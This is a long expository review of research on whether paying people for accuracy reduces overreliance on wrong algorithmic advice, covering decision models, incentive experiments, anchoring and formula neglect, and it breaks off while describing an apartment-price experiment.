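# Monetary incentives for accuracy and the acceptance of wrong algorithmic advice

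## Why pay for accuracy is used to test explanations of overreliance

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, produced by a rule, a statistical model or an AI system, that a person is free to follow or reject. Examples include a risk score given to a loan officer and a chatbot's answer to a question. People often follow such advice when it is wrong. To find out why, researchers have paid some participants more than others for correct decisions, then checked whether the better-paid participants reject more of the wrong advice.

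A Kentucky lawsuit illustrates the harm that following bad advice can cause outside the laboratory. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the plaintiff accuses a police detective of relying solely on a facial recognition match to identify a check fraud suspect. The match pointed to the wrong man, who went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the check. According to the complaint, the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead, so an officer has to establish identity some other way. The judge has refused to dismiss the suit, but that does not establish that the allegations are true.

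Suppose, though, that a detective did act this way. The detective may have thought that an afternoon of phone calls to the bank was too much work for one bad check, or that the calls were pointless because the software was far better at matching faces than any officer. We can't tell from the arrest alone which explanation is right.

Overreliance means accepting algorithmic advice when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this behavior from trust, which is an attitude, and point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A related term, automation bias, is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Trusting the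 Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it in a review of research on people and automation. People make errors of commission, such as overreliance, when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

An accuracy incentive is pay that depends on whether the final decision is correct, through a reward, a penalty or both. Flat pay doesn't depend on accuracy. The stakes are the difference in pay between a correct and an incorrect decision. For example, the stakes are ten cents if a correct decision earns ten cents and an incorrect one earns nothing, or if a correct decision earns five cents and an incorrect one loses five.

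### Saved effort or mistaken belief

On the effort-based account, people accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of this account. A person who receives a prediction from an AI can do the task alone, verify the prediction, or accept it unchecked, and chooses by weighing the time and thought each option takes against its likely benefit. The paper gives the example that people rarely pick a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. The same person might well accept the suggestion for a message that hardly matters. The paper contrasts this view with explanations that attribute overreliance to cognitive bias or badly calibrated trust, which make it look like something people cannot help. If people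 are choosing whether to check the advice, a larger benefit from being right should change their choice.

On the belief-based account, people accept wrong advice because they think it is more likely to be right than their own answer. Ibrahim and colleagues find that definitions of overreliance from several disciplines agree that it results from misaligned trust or expectations. For chatbots, they list likely sources of this misalignment, including a confident tone, citations and fluent prose, which users can mistake for signs that the content is correct. People who judge the machine accurately but underestimate their own ability will defer just as readily.

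If the effort-based account is right, paying more for accuracy should lead people to spend more time on each decision and override more of the wrong advice. The effect on right advice is less obvious. People who check it will mostly confirm it, but they will sometimes make a mistake and reject a correct recommendation. Overrides of right advice may therefore increase too, though by less than overrides of wrong advice.

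If the belief-based account is right, higher pay for accuracy should not change either override rate much. A person who thinks the algorithm knows better expects to earn less by overriding it, and the expected loss grows as correct answers pay more. Time spent should also stay about the same, but it is weak evidence on its own because someone who trusts the algorithm may spend longer on a better-paid question and still accept the advice.

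### The accept-or-solve rule

A simple algebraic model makes these predictions more precise. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) modeled when a person would use an AI system's output, so that they could train systems to work well with people. In their model, the person either accepts the recommendation, which takes no effort, or ignores it and solves the task, which does. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) keeps this model but lets the reward for a correct answer vary, which the earlier paper had fixed at 1. It uses the model to explain overreliance, then tests a bonus for people who solve the task themselves.

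The rule has five ingredients:

- P_AI is the chance that the AI's recommendation is correct.
- P_H is the chance that the person is correct when solving the task alone.
- γ (gamma) is the reward for a correct final decision.
- β (beta) is the penalty for an incorrect one.
- λ (lambda) is the cost of the effort that solving takes, in the same units as the pay.

Accepting the advice brings the reward with probability P_AI and the penalty otherwise, so its expected value is P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β. Solving the task is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ, because the person spends the effort whether or not the answer turns out right. Accepting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when its value is at least as large as that of solving. The terms in β alone cancel, and dividing what remains by γ + β gives the rule:

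P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Without the last term, the rule would be to choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. The last term lowers the threshold for accepting the AI's answer because accepting takes little effort, and its denominator, γ + β, represents the stakes. In one case that Bansal and colleagues plot, the person never makes a mistake, the effort of solving counts as a loss of half a unit, and the stakes are two units. The threshold is then 0.75, so even a person who is always right would accept advice that has a one in four chance of being wrong.

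A less gifted person might get 80 percent of the questions right alone (P_H = 0.80), believe the AI gets 70 percent right (P_AI = 0.70), and want 3 cents for the effort of solving a question. Solving it rather than accepting the AI's answer raises the chance of being correct by 10 percentage points, which increases expected pay by a tenth of the stakes. The person therefore solves the question when the stakes exceed 30 cents.

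| Stakes | Bar that P_AI must reach | Gain in expected pay from solving, if P_AI = 0.70 | Choice if P_AI = 0.70 | Choice if P_AI = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.50 | 1 cent | Accept | Accept |
| 30 cents | 0.70 | 3 cents | Indifferent | Accept |
| 50 cents | 0.74 | 5 cents | Solve | Accept |

At 10 cents the person knowingly takes the worse answer, and at 50 cents they do the work. The switch comes at 30 cents. The last column is for a person who differs only in believing that the AI is right 90 percent of the time. For this person the bar rises toward 0.80 as the stakes grow but never reaches 0.90, so even a thousand-dollar bonus would not change their decision and would only make working alone look like a worse choice.

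Experimenters therefore vary pay for accuracy, which changes γ + β and, they hope, nothing else in the formula. Someone who switches from accepting the AI's answer to solving the problem themselves as the stakes rise must already have thought their own answer was more likely to be right. Even so, they may need high stakes to switch if they think the AI is only slightly less accurate. If they think the difference is one percentage point, the stakes must exceed 3 dollars to justify 3 cents' worth of effort. Holstein and colleagues note that the distortion shrinks as the stakes grow but disappears only when the cost of effort is zero.

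They conclude that overreliance can arise even among perfectly rational people with perfect information. In their model, people overrely when they accept advice even though their own answer was more likely to be right. Experimenters mostly count how often people accept advice that turned out to be wrong, which can include cases where accepting it was reasonable. Someone who correctly judges an AI to be 90 percent accurate, and sensibly defers to it, will still follow a wrong recommendation one time in ten. Some of what experiments count as overreliance is therefore sensible reliance on advice that happened to be wrong.

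The model also assumes that the AI reports its chance of being right accurately and that the person believes the figure. In practice, people have to guess the quantities in the rule, so their choices depend on their beliefs. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of earlier modeling work, in which reliance depends on how correct people think the AI is, how correct they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose. Even λ is partly a guess, because a person who accepts the advice never finds out how much work the task would have been. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people misjudge how hard it would be to complete a task without AI. Someone who expects 6 cents' worth of effort when the task really takes 3 will keep accepting the advice until the stakes reach 60 cents.

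Under flat pay, γ and β are both zero, and the rule predicts that everyone will accept all advice because any effort is wasted. But people also care about being right for reasons unrelated to money, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they do not explore intrinsic rewards. The stakes participants feel are therefore larger than those the experimenter sets, by an unknown amount, and a few extra cents may change them a lot or very little. This makes a null result from a small bonus less informative than the formula alone suggests.

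### Checking the advice instead of redoing the work

The rule leaves out something people do all the time, which is to give the advice a quick look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, add this third option. Their worker can hand the task to the AI, check the output with more or less effort, and redo the task on finding an error. Write d for the chance that a check catches an error when there is one. In the notation of the accept-or-solve rule, the value of checking, compared with accepting blindly, is

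(1 − P_AI) × d × (P_H × stakes − λ) − cost of the check

The first factor matters most here. Checking helps only when the advice is wrong, so a check seems less worthwhile the more accurate the person thinks the AI is. Suppose the person from the table can make a quick check that costs 1 cent and catches half of all errors. If this person thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time, checking becomes worthwhile once the stakes pass about 12 cents. At 90 percent, the stakes must pass about 29 cents.

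The claim that pay makes no difference to people with a high opinion of the AI is strictly true only when they must either accept its advice unchecked or do all the work themselves. If they can check the advice with little effort, they may also respond to pay, though only at a higher level than people who trust the AI less. The exception is people who think the AI is never wrong, whom no bonus would affect. The possibility that people who trust the AI still respond to pay is one of several reasons why the effects of pay do not match the two accounts neatly.

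Huang and colleagues show that workers in their model can delegate too much to the AI without any bias or false belief, solely to save effort. The excess grows when the workers also overestimate the AI. Both causes can therefore affect the same person, and records of everyday work will not distinguish them. Huang and colleagues apply their model to one clinician's results on 38 diagnostic cases to illustrate it, not to test it. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's output did so in 15, while taking about a third less time per case. A difference of two cases is too small to support a conclusion. Even if it held over thousands of cases, it could come from a busy clinician who gave up a little accuracy to save a lot of time, or from one who thought the AI was better than it was.

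### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment that varies pay for accuracy can better test explanations of overreliance, if it uses the right measures. The simplest is the override rate, the share of recommendations that a person rejects. The follow rate is the share they accept. The experimenter needs to calculate these rates separately for right and wrong advice, because a bonus might just make people reject more advice of both kinds.

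Suppose that participants on flat pay override 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones. With a bonus, they override 50 percent of the wrong ones, so overreliance drops from 70 to 50 percent. If they still override 10 percent of the right ones, the bonus has made them better at telling good advice from bad. If they now override 30 percent of the right ones, it has only made them more inclined to reject advice. If each question has two possible answers and four in five recommendations are right, overall accuracy rises from 78 to 82 percent in the first case and falls to 66 percent in the second, even though overreliance drops by the same amount.

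Selectivity is how much more often a person overrides wrong advice than right advice. In the example, it is 20 percentage points on flat pay. With a bonus, it rises to 40 if the bonus sharpens people's judgment and stays at 20 if it makes them contrary. The accept-or-solve rule implies that selectivity should rise when pay gets people to do their own work. A person might answer two-answer questions correctly 80 percent of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. If they switch from accepting all advice to solving every question themselves, they will override 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of right ones, so their selectivity will rise from zero to 60 points.

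Another problem with counting how often people agree with a machine, Ibrahim and colleagues explain, is that a person may have reached the same answer independently. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice. They can then report the switch fraction, which is how often people replace their first answer with the machine's. For numerical estimates, they can report the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their own figure toward the recommended one.

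People who answer independently can also be wrong, and for the same reason as the algorithm, so there is a case for including a group that gets no advice. This group's accuracy on the same task is the unaided baseline. The loss from wrong advice is that baseline minus the accuracy of people who received wrong advice at the same level of pay.

Experimenters can easily overlook the need for an unaided group on the same pay. Suppose that on flat pay, people get 60 percent of the questions right unaided and 40 percent right when the advice is wrong, a loss of 20 points. With a bonus, accuracy under wrong advice rises to 50 percent. An experimenter with no unaided group on the same bonus would probably report that the bonus had reduced overreliance. The report would be correct if unaided accuracy had stayed at 60 percent, because the loss would have halved to 10 points. But if the bonus also raised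 unaided accuracy to 70 percent, the loss is still 20 points. People tried harder and got more questions right, but the wrong advice did as much harm as before.

Some experiments also test monetary incentives without AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants faced monetary stakes both with and without AI advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered an accuracy bonus to human raters with and without AI assistance. It reported overreliance separately from underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, and found that the bonus did not appear to reduce overreliance.

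Even without assistance, their raters did worse on the examples that the model got wrong. People and models tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so the comparison with unaided performance has to use the same questions. An unaided baseline averaged over all the questions, including the easy ones, will make wrong advice look more harmful than it was.

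## What higher pay does to judgment errors when no machine gives advice

A bonus may persuade people to stop accepting an algorithm's answers, but this helps them little if their own answers are wrong. The accept-or-solve rule takes a person's chance of being right alone, P_H, as given. Economists and psychologists have tested for decades whether people make fewer errors when they earn more for being right, mostly in experiments without advice. Their results give a rough idea of what a bonus could achieve even if nobody trusted the algorithm.

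### Effort and the skill to use it

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared people on no performance pay, low pay or high pay. Higher pay most often left average performance unchanged. It helped most often in judgment tasks where trying harder makes a difference, and in dull work such as copying data, where all three studies found an improvement. Memory performance improved in three studies, stayed the same in three and got worse in one. In multivariate prediction, where people forecast an outcome from several clues, pay helped in two studies and hurt in four. Introducing modest performance pay made a difference more often than multiplying it did.

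Camerer and Hogarth's survey was informal. They mostly used studies they already knew of, and they counted results instead of pooling the data. They warn that some of the null results may come from samples too small to show an effect.

Their explanation uses three terms from the economics of production. Labor is mental effort. Capital is what a person already knows how to do, including formulas, rules of thumb and practice with similar problems. Production is what the task requires. Pay can get more labor out of people during an hour in a laboratory, but it can't give them much capital, because skills take days or years to build. Higher pay should therefore improve performance only if people have the skill the task needs and aren't already using it fully.

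Two experiments in the review show that higher pay can fail to improve accuracy when a task is very easy or very hard. In an easy mental arithmetic task, people's pupils widened more when the pay was higher, a sign of effort, but people already got 88 percent right on low pay and did no better on high pay. In a very difficult bidding problem, real money did not improve the bids, because hardly anyone can work out the best one.

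Skill also varies between people doing the same task. In a 1990 experiment that the review covers, Awasthi and Pratt gave participants problems that tend to produce errors about probability, sample size and sunk costs. They paid some participants $2.42 in 1997 dollars for each correct answer. Those participants spent 5.7 minutes on the task instead of 4.2, but the share who made errors only fell from 46 to 41 percent. The share fell from 44 to 21 percent among people who scored high on a test of perceptual differentiation, which Camerer and Hogarth treat as one measure of intelligence, while those who scored lower did not improve.

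This complicates the test of the two accounts of overreliance. A bonus that gets people to do their own work raises selectivity if they are capable, but not if they can only guess. Suppose people who can only guess start out accepting every recommendation, four in five recommendations are right, and each question has two possible answers. If the bonus gets them to answer on their own, they override half of the wrong advice and half of the right advice. Overreliance falls from 100 to 50 percent, but selectivity stays at zero and overall accuracy drops from 80 to 50 percent.

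People might also look for a mistake, fail to find one and follow the recommendation. Higher pay would then have no effect on override rates, as the belief-based account predicts, even if people initially had little trust in the algorithm. A null result can therefore mean that people lacked the skill to check the advice, rather than that they were lazy or trusted it too much.

### A month's income for a right answer

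Most laboratory payments are small, so Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people think more clearly when much more money is at stake. They recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer a bonus worth more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 Kenyan shillings. Each student first answered two questions without any bonus, then two of a different type, one of which the experimenters picked at random to count for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 shillings, about $1.30 or $130.

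The questions tested four well-known errors. One is base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is. Students were told, for example, that 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and how often the test is positive for women with and without the disease. They then had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive test had cancer. The answer is about 8 percent, but people usually give a much higher figure. The Wason selection task asks which of four cards a person must turn over to check an if-then rule. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The fourth error is anchoring, in which a person's estimate moves toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

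The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one. This is how students did on the questions with a definite right answer, at the two levels of bonus:

| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 | Seconds per question, $130 | Correct, $1.30 | Correct, $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
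| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Card selection, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Card selection, intuitive | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

The larger bonus clearly made people try harder, with response times 39 percent higher than with the small bonus across all the tasks, including anchoring. But the ten-point gain on the reflection test was the only statistically significant improvement. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the abstract problems, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the intuitive ones. People did not spend noticeably longer with the small bonus than with no bonus, although this comparison is less reliable because the unpaid questions always came first.

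Enke and colleagues think most of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which people do not find just by working longer. Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The reflection test is different because its wrong answers are easy to disprove. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. For most people, the answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 shillings. It is easy to check that the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120. The correct answer is 5. One of the chatbot experiments used puzzles of this type, so higher pay was more likely to help there than it would be with most judgment problems.

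Overconfidence could also explain why the bonuses had so little effect. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated their confidence in their reflection test answers at 6.2 on average, although only 39 percent of the answers were right. Their ratings hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Someone who is sure of an answer has no reason to recheck it, whatever the bonus. If these students had received advice that disagreed with them, the same overconfidence would have led them to reject it too often, whether it was right or wrong.

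Experts expected the money to help more than it did. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly researchers, to use the unpaid students' performance to predict the results with bonuses. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25 percent and the large one by another 25 percent.

### Small gains that single experiments can miss

Other researchers have examined whether the ten-point difference on one task holds up across studies. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found no effect of monetary incentives on the score. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled only studies that directly compared people with and without an incentive, with 2,836 participants in total. Incentives raised scores by 0.21 standard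 deviations, which means the average person with an incentive does better than roughly 58 percent of those without one. They also reanalyzed most of the 2015 data and found a significant effect of pay there too, once they included only monetary incentives and accounted for the amounts.

The result is much the same for the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) pools data from 3,276 people and reports that incentives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.40, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. If 30 percent of people get a problem right without an incentive, about 38 percent would get it right with one.

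Most studies of the conjunction fallacy found no significant effect of higher pay, as one would expect if the effect is real but small. An experimenter needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. An experiment on AI advice with 50 people per group could easily miss a gain of this size, so a null result would be weak evidence about whether people trust the AI.

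It is less clear that larger payments help more. Yechiam and Zeif found that the amount mattered for the reflection test, and Enke and colleagues' results for that test agree, but the amount made no difference in the conjunction studies. The gains are modest, and the participants were not shown anyone else's answer that they could copy.

### Applying a rule and discovering one

Enke and colleagues compared problems that differ in many ways, so their explanation for why pay helped with only some is partly a guess. Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, came closer to isolating the reason by using the same materials for two kinds of task. The materials were eight cards, each showing a square or a triangle that was large or small and black or white. A rule divided the cards into two groups. An easy rule might put all the large shapes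 in one group, while a harder one might group black triangles with white squares.

In five of their experiments, people had to discover the rule by guessing each card's category and finding out whether they were right. They then took a test on all eight cards. In the first experiment, 418 people were split into groups for whom a perfect score gave a 6.25, 50 or 100 percent chance of winning $10. The best-paid group did no better than the others. The researchers then doubled the number of practice rounds, replaced the chance of a prize with a guaranteed payment, and had the same people play for both low and high stakes. In the fifth experiment, 318 people played two games for tickets worth 2 cents each and two for tickets worth $1.23. Neither accuracy nor response time clearly increased. The evidence against any effect was fairly weak for the harder rules, so a small benefit remains possible.

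In the sixth experiment, the rule stayed on the screen. People saw 24 cards at a time, always split 13 to 11 between two groups, and had to decide which group had more. A correct answer earned between 0 and 32 points, and each point above a total of 100 added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. This time, the 200 participants spent longer on the more valuable questions and got more of them right, although accuracy rose much less than time spent.

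Osborn Popp and colleagues point out that money does not give people new rules to try or more working memory, the limited capacity to hold several things in mind. They allow that hundreds of dollars might have worked where ten did not. In their study, people looking for card rules did not spend longer on the task when offered more money, whereas the students in Nairobi worked longer on hard problems but mostly failed to improve.

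Checking an algorithm's advice can resemble either task. A person who knows how to test an answer, say by adding up a column of figures or opening a cited document, has a rule to apply, and a bonus should get them to apply it more carefully. If they have to work out what might be wrong with a fluent and plausible argument, the task is closer to discovery, and a bonus is less likely to help, even if they suspect the argument is wrong.

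### Wrong answers from other people

In a type of experiment that goes back to Solomon Asch in the 1950s, a participant answers a question after hearing several confederates, who are working for the experimenter, give the same wrong answer. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, varied the difficulty of the task and the incentive to be accurate. People with a stronger incentive followed the confederates less when the task was easy but more when it was hard. The increase on the hard task appeared in both of the paper's studies.

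The effort-based account predicts the result for the easy task. People who look carefully can see that the others are wrong, and an incentive makes them look. The result for the hard task fits the account less well. If people had copied the confederates only to save effort, a stronger incentive should have reduced the copying there too, or at worst left it unchanged.

A better explanation is that people who can't tell the answer for themselves treat the others' agreement as evidence, and rely on it more when being right matters. The accept-or-solve rule does not quite predict this, because it implies that someone who thinks the others are more likely to be right will follow them at any stakes, with or without a bonus. For conformity to rise, some people must have been ignoring the answer that seemed more likely to be right when the stakes were low, perhaps because they were careless or preferred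 to give their own answer.

Camerer and Hogarth describe something similar in experiments where people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. The best strategy is to bet every time on the light that comes on more often, but people vary their bets, possibly out of boredom. Higher stakes made them stick more consistently to the option they believed was better. In one experiment, they chose the likelier light 70 percent of the time without pay, and 77 and then 93 percent of the time as the stakes rose.

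The same could happen with an algorithm. If people think it is more accurate than they are and cannot check it, a bonus might stop them from overriding it on a whim. They would then follow more of its advice, including the wrong advice. I am cautious about applying the result directly to algorithms, though, because people may also go along with a group to avoid standing out, and a computer program does not create that pressure.

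### Estimates that start from a given number

Advice often comes as a number, which people can adjust instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Research on anchoring covers how a starting number, or anchor, influences an estimate. People may supply the anchor themselves, as when someone estimates the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water and adjusting downward, because they know vodka freezes at a lower temperature. An experimenter can also supply the anchor, for example by asking whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920 and then asking for the exact year.

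Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that anchors people generate themselves work differently from anchors provided by someone else. People adjust away from their own anchor by deliberate effort and tend to stop too soon. An anchor from someone else brings to mind information that fits it, so the person's view of the question has already shifted before they start to adjust. One experiment tested financial incentives, and another, with only 48 participants, tested warnings about anchoring. Incentives and warnings both affected estimates when people had generated their own anchors, but not when the experimenter had provided them.

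An algorithm's estimate is a number provided by someone else, so on this view a bonus should do little to free people from its influence. The results of Enke and colleagues' anchoring questions fit this view. They generated an anchor near 20 or near 80 from each student's phone number and year of birth, then asked for estimates such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. An anchor 10 units higher raised the average estimate by about 5 units, with either bonus. Students probably weren't trusting the number's source or copying it to save effort, since it plainly had nothing to do with Jupiter. People may likewise move toward an algorithm's figure partly for reasons that have little to do with what they think of the algorithm.

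Other evidence suggests that pay can reduce judgment errors. In an experiment by Wright and Anderson that Camerer and Hogarth list, people judged probabilities after seeing a random high or low anchor. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' judgments was 23.5 percentage points without performance pay and 16 points when the best 45 of 77 participants shared a prize of about $371 in 1997 dollars.

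Simmons and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They found that people with more reason to be accurate moved further from an anchor, even one the experimenter had provided, as long as they were certain which direction to move in. When they were uncertain, the extra motivation did not increase how far their final estimate was from the anchor. Some people may adjust upward and others downward, so the adjustments cancel out in the average.

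The evidence on warnings has also weakened. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated Epley and Gilovich's test of warnings in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* and found that warnings did not change the size of the anchoring effect. They did not test pay, but their result is a reason to be careful with Epley and Gilovich's distinction between the two kinds of anchor.

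For numerical advice, how much a bonus helps probably depends more on whether people know the direction of the error than on who supplied the number. People who receive an algorithm's estimate often don't know whether it is too high or too low, and a bonus doesn't change that. A bonus should help more when, for example, a driver already knows that the navigation app underestimates Friday traffic.

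## Pay and the use of helpful decision rules and price estimates

Without advice, people who earn more for accuracy usually try harder and sometimes do a little better. But in early experiments with algorithmic advice, participants had a simple formula that predicted better than they could, and those who earned money for correct predictions used it less and made more mistakes.

Participants' best strategy in these experiments was to follow the formula every time, so the experiments did not measure overreliance. They are still relevant to the two accounts, because both predict how pay should change people's use of advice.

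### A formula that paid participants abandoned

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen ran the best-known of these experiments in 1986. As Camerer and Hogarth describe it, participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted whether each one had won honors. Grades made honors more or less likely but did not determine them, so nobody could expect to get every student right. The researchers gave participants a simple formula for predicting honors from grades, told them it was right 70 percent of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat.

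Participants who earned nothing for accuracy generally used the formula and predicted correctly for 66 percent of the students. Those who could earn ten cents per prediction tended to abandon it and were right for 63 percent. Participants could have expected to get 70 percent right by always following the formula.

The loss was small in absolute terms, about half a prediction over 20 students, or six cents. But the paid participants had no good reason to depart from the formula at all. According to *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022), Arkes and colleagues had simulated the data so that any information outside the formula was random. Participants therefore could not tell from a student's record when the formula would be wrong, however long they studied it.

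This makes it possible to estimate how often people overrode the formula. If they picked the cases more or less at random, each override had only a 30 percent chance of being right. The unpaid participants' accuracy of 66 percent would then mean that they overrode about one prediction in ten, and the paid participants' 63 percent would mean that they overrode about one in six. Under that assumption, pay would have led people to override more predictions without making them better at spotting the wrong ones.

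In Ashton's (1990) *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, people predicted companies' bond ratings by choosing among four categories, using three measures of financial performance. Pay improved performance among people without a decision aid, but worsened it among people who had a formula to help them, as it had in the honors task. According to Camerer and Hogarth's summary, people without the formula averaged 4.64 correct ratings. The average rose to 5.58, and scores varied less, when the two best of 51 participants could each win a prize of about $121 in 1997 dollars. Telling people how they were doing raised the average to 5.55, and making them justify their ratings in writing raised it to 5.31.

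Prizes for the top two make the results harder to interpret. Everyone who copies the formula every time gets the same score, so a person may have to depart from it and hope to be lucky to finish near the top. Camerer and Hogarth note that tournaments should in theory encourage this kind of risk-taking, but that researchers have not tested this carefully. If Ashton's participants with the formula competed for similar prizes, some may have abandoned it as a sensible gamble. That can't explain the results of the honors task, where each participant's pay depended only on their own predictions.

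### How extra effort could make predictions worse

Samuels and Whitecotton found the negative effect of pay again in 2011. In their analysis, pay makes people work harder, but people who already have a good formula can do little with the extra effort except second-guess the formula. Camerer and Hogarth explain the earlier experiments the same way, saying that paid people ignore the formula or add their own judgment to it, which makes their predictions worse. They acknowledge that Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly, so the extra effort in that study is inferred from the results.

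Under the accept-or-solve rule, effort can explain both why people follow bad advice and why they reject good advice, because higher stakes make people act more on their beliefs about who is more accurate. Suppose a participant believes they can judge 75 percent of the students correctly alone, compared with the formula's 70 percent, and wants half a cent for the effort of judging each student. Working alone then seems worthwhile once the stakes exceed ten cents per student. If the participant would really get only 60 percent right, working alone at those stakes costs them an average of one cent per student compared with following the formula.

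On this explanation, effort accounts for why pay changed people's behavior, but a mistaken belief accounts for why it made them worse.

There is good evidence that people hold such beliefs. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes another task that Arkes, Dawes and Christensen used in 1986. Participants took a quiz on baseball, then guessed which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. The researchers told them that they would be right about 75 percent of the time if they always picked the player whose team had finished highest in the standings. People who did well on the quiz used this rule less and guessed worse than people who did badly, but they were more confident in their guesses.

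That is only a correlation, so Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence. Their participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether the person favored physician-assisted suicide. They could also see the answers of a statistical equation that was right 77 percent of the time, but they rarely looked, and they performed worse than the equation. Telling them the correct answers as they went along did not correct their overconfidence. In the third experiment, stronger feedback on how participants' confidence compared with their accuracy did reduce it, and those participants relied on the equation more and made better judgments. Pay played no part in this result, but the result shows that people's opinion of their own ability affects how much they use a formula.

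Another possible cause is impatience with mistakes. A person who follows a formula that is right 70 percent of the time will be wrong about six times in 20, and may want to try something else after each miss. Arkes and colleagues suggested that this impatience leads people who learn the outcomes to switch strategies. Because the outcomes are partly random, they can't tell whether they are giving up a bad strategy or the best one available. Pay gives them more reason to mind each miss. Camerer and Hogarth report a result that fits this explanation. In a forecasting task where people learned from two clues, pay improved performance when the scoring was lenient. When the scoring punished inaccurate forecasts harshly, pay made people experiment more and do worse.

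Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the studies in which pay hurt performance to be controversial, and suggested that researchers start by trying to replicate them.

### Predicting first-year grades

Neumann and colleagues did something close to that. Their 171 participants, most of them students in the Netherlands, predicted the first-year grades of real applicants to a psychology program. They made 20 predictions, then another 20 a month later. For each applicant, they saw a high school grade average, a score on an admission test and a personal statement of up to 250 words. They also saw a formula's prediction. The formula combined the high school average with the test score and explained about a quarter of the variation in first-year grades. After each prediction, participants learned the applicant's actual grade.

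Some participants could earn up to €5 in total. On the Dutch ten-point grading scale, a prediction earned 12.5 cents if it was within 0.5 points of the actual grade, 7.5 cents if within 0.7 points, and 2.5 cents if within 1 point. The researchers also showed some participants a ten-minute video on why formulas predict better than people. They expected pay to increase use of the formula among people who had watched the video and to decrease it among everyone else.

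Instead, paid participants stayed somewhat closer to the formula overall. The difference was small and only just statistically significant (p = .041), so it could be a fluke. There was no clear sign that the video changed the effect of pay. Neumann and colleagues say they cannot give a reasonable explanation for the difference, but they suggest that confident people might respond to higher stakes by adding their own judgment, while less confident people might be glad to have a formula.

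The benefit of pay for accuracy was even less clear. In every group, participants' predictions correlated less strongly with the actual grades than the formula's did. The gap was 0.19 both for people who had neither pay nor the video and for people who had only pay. It was 0.16 for those who had only watched the video and 0.10 for those who had both. Pay may have helped people who had learned why they should use the formula, but the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

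### Estimating apartment prices

A much larger experiment gave clearer evidence that pay increases reliance on good advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), 1,489 people with an average age of about 25 estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. They saw a photo, a description, review scores and a map for each apartment. They received fixed pay, pay based on their own performance, or pay based on their result in a tournament.

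Within each pay scheme, some participants worked without advice, while others made their own estimate, received one from an AI algorithm, and could then revise their answer. The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it was trained on data from real Vienna listings. Its inputs included the number of beds, the district and the average review score, but not the photo or the written description. A further group received advice that the researchers described as combining the model with the expertise of five people who knew the Vienna market.

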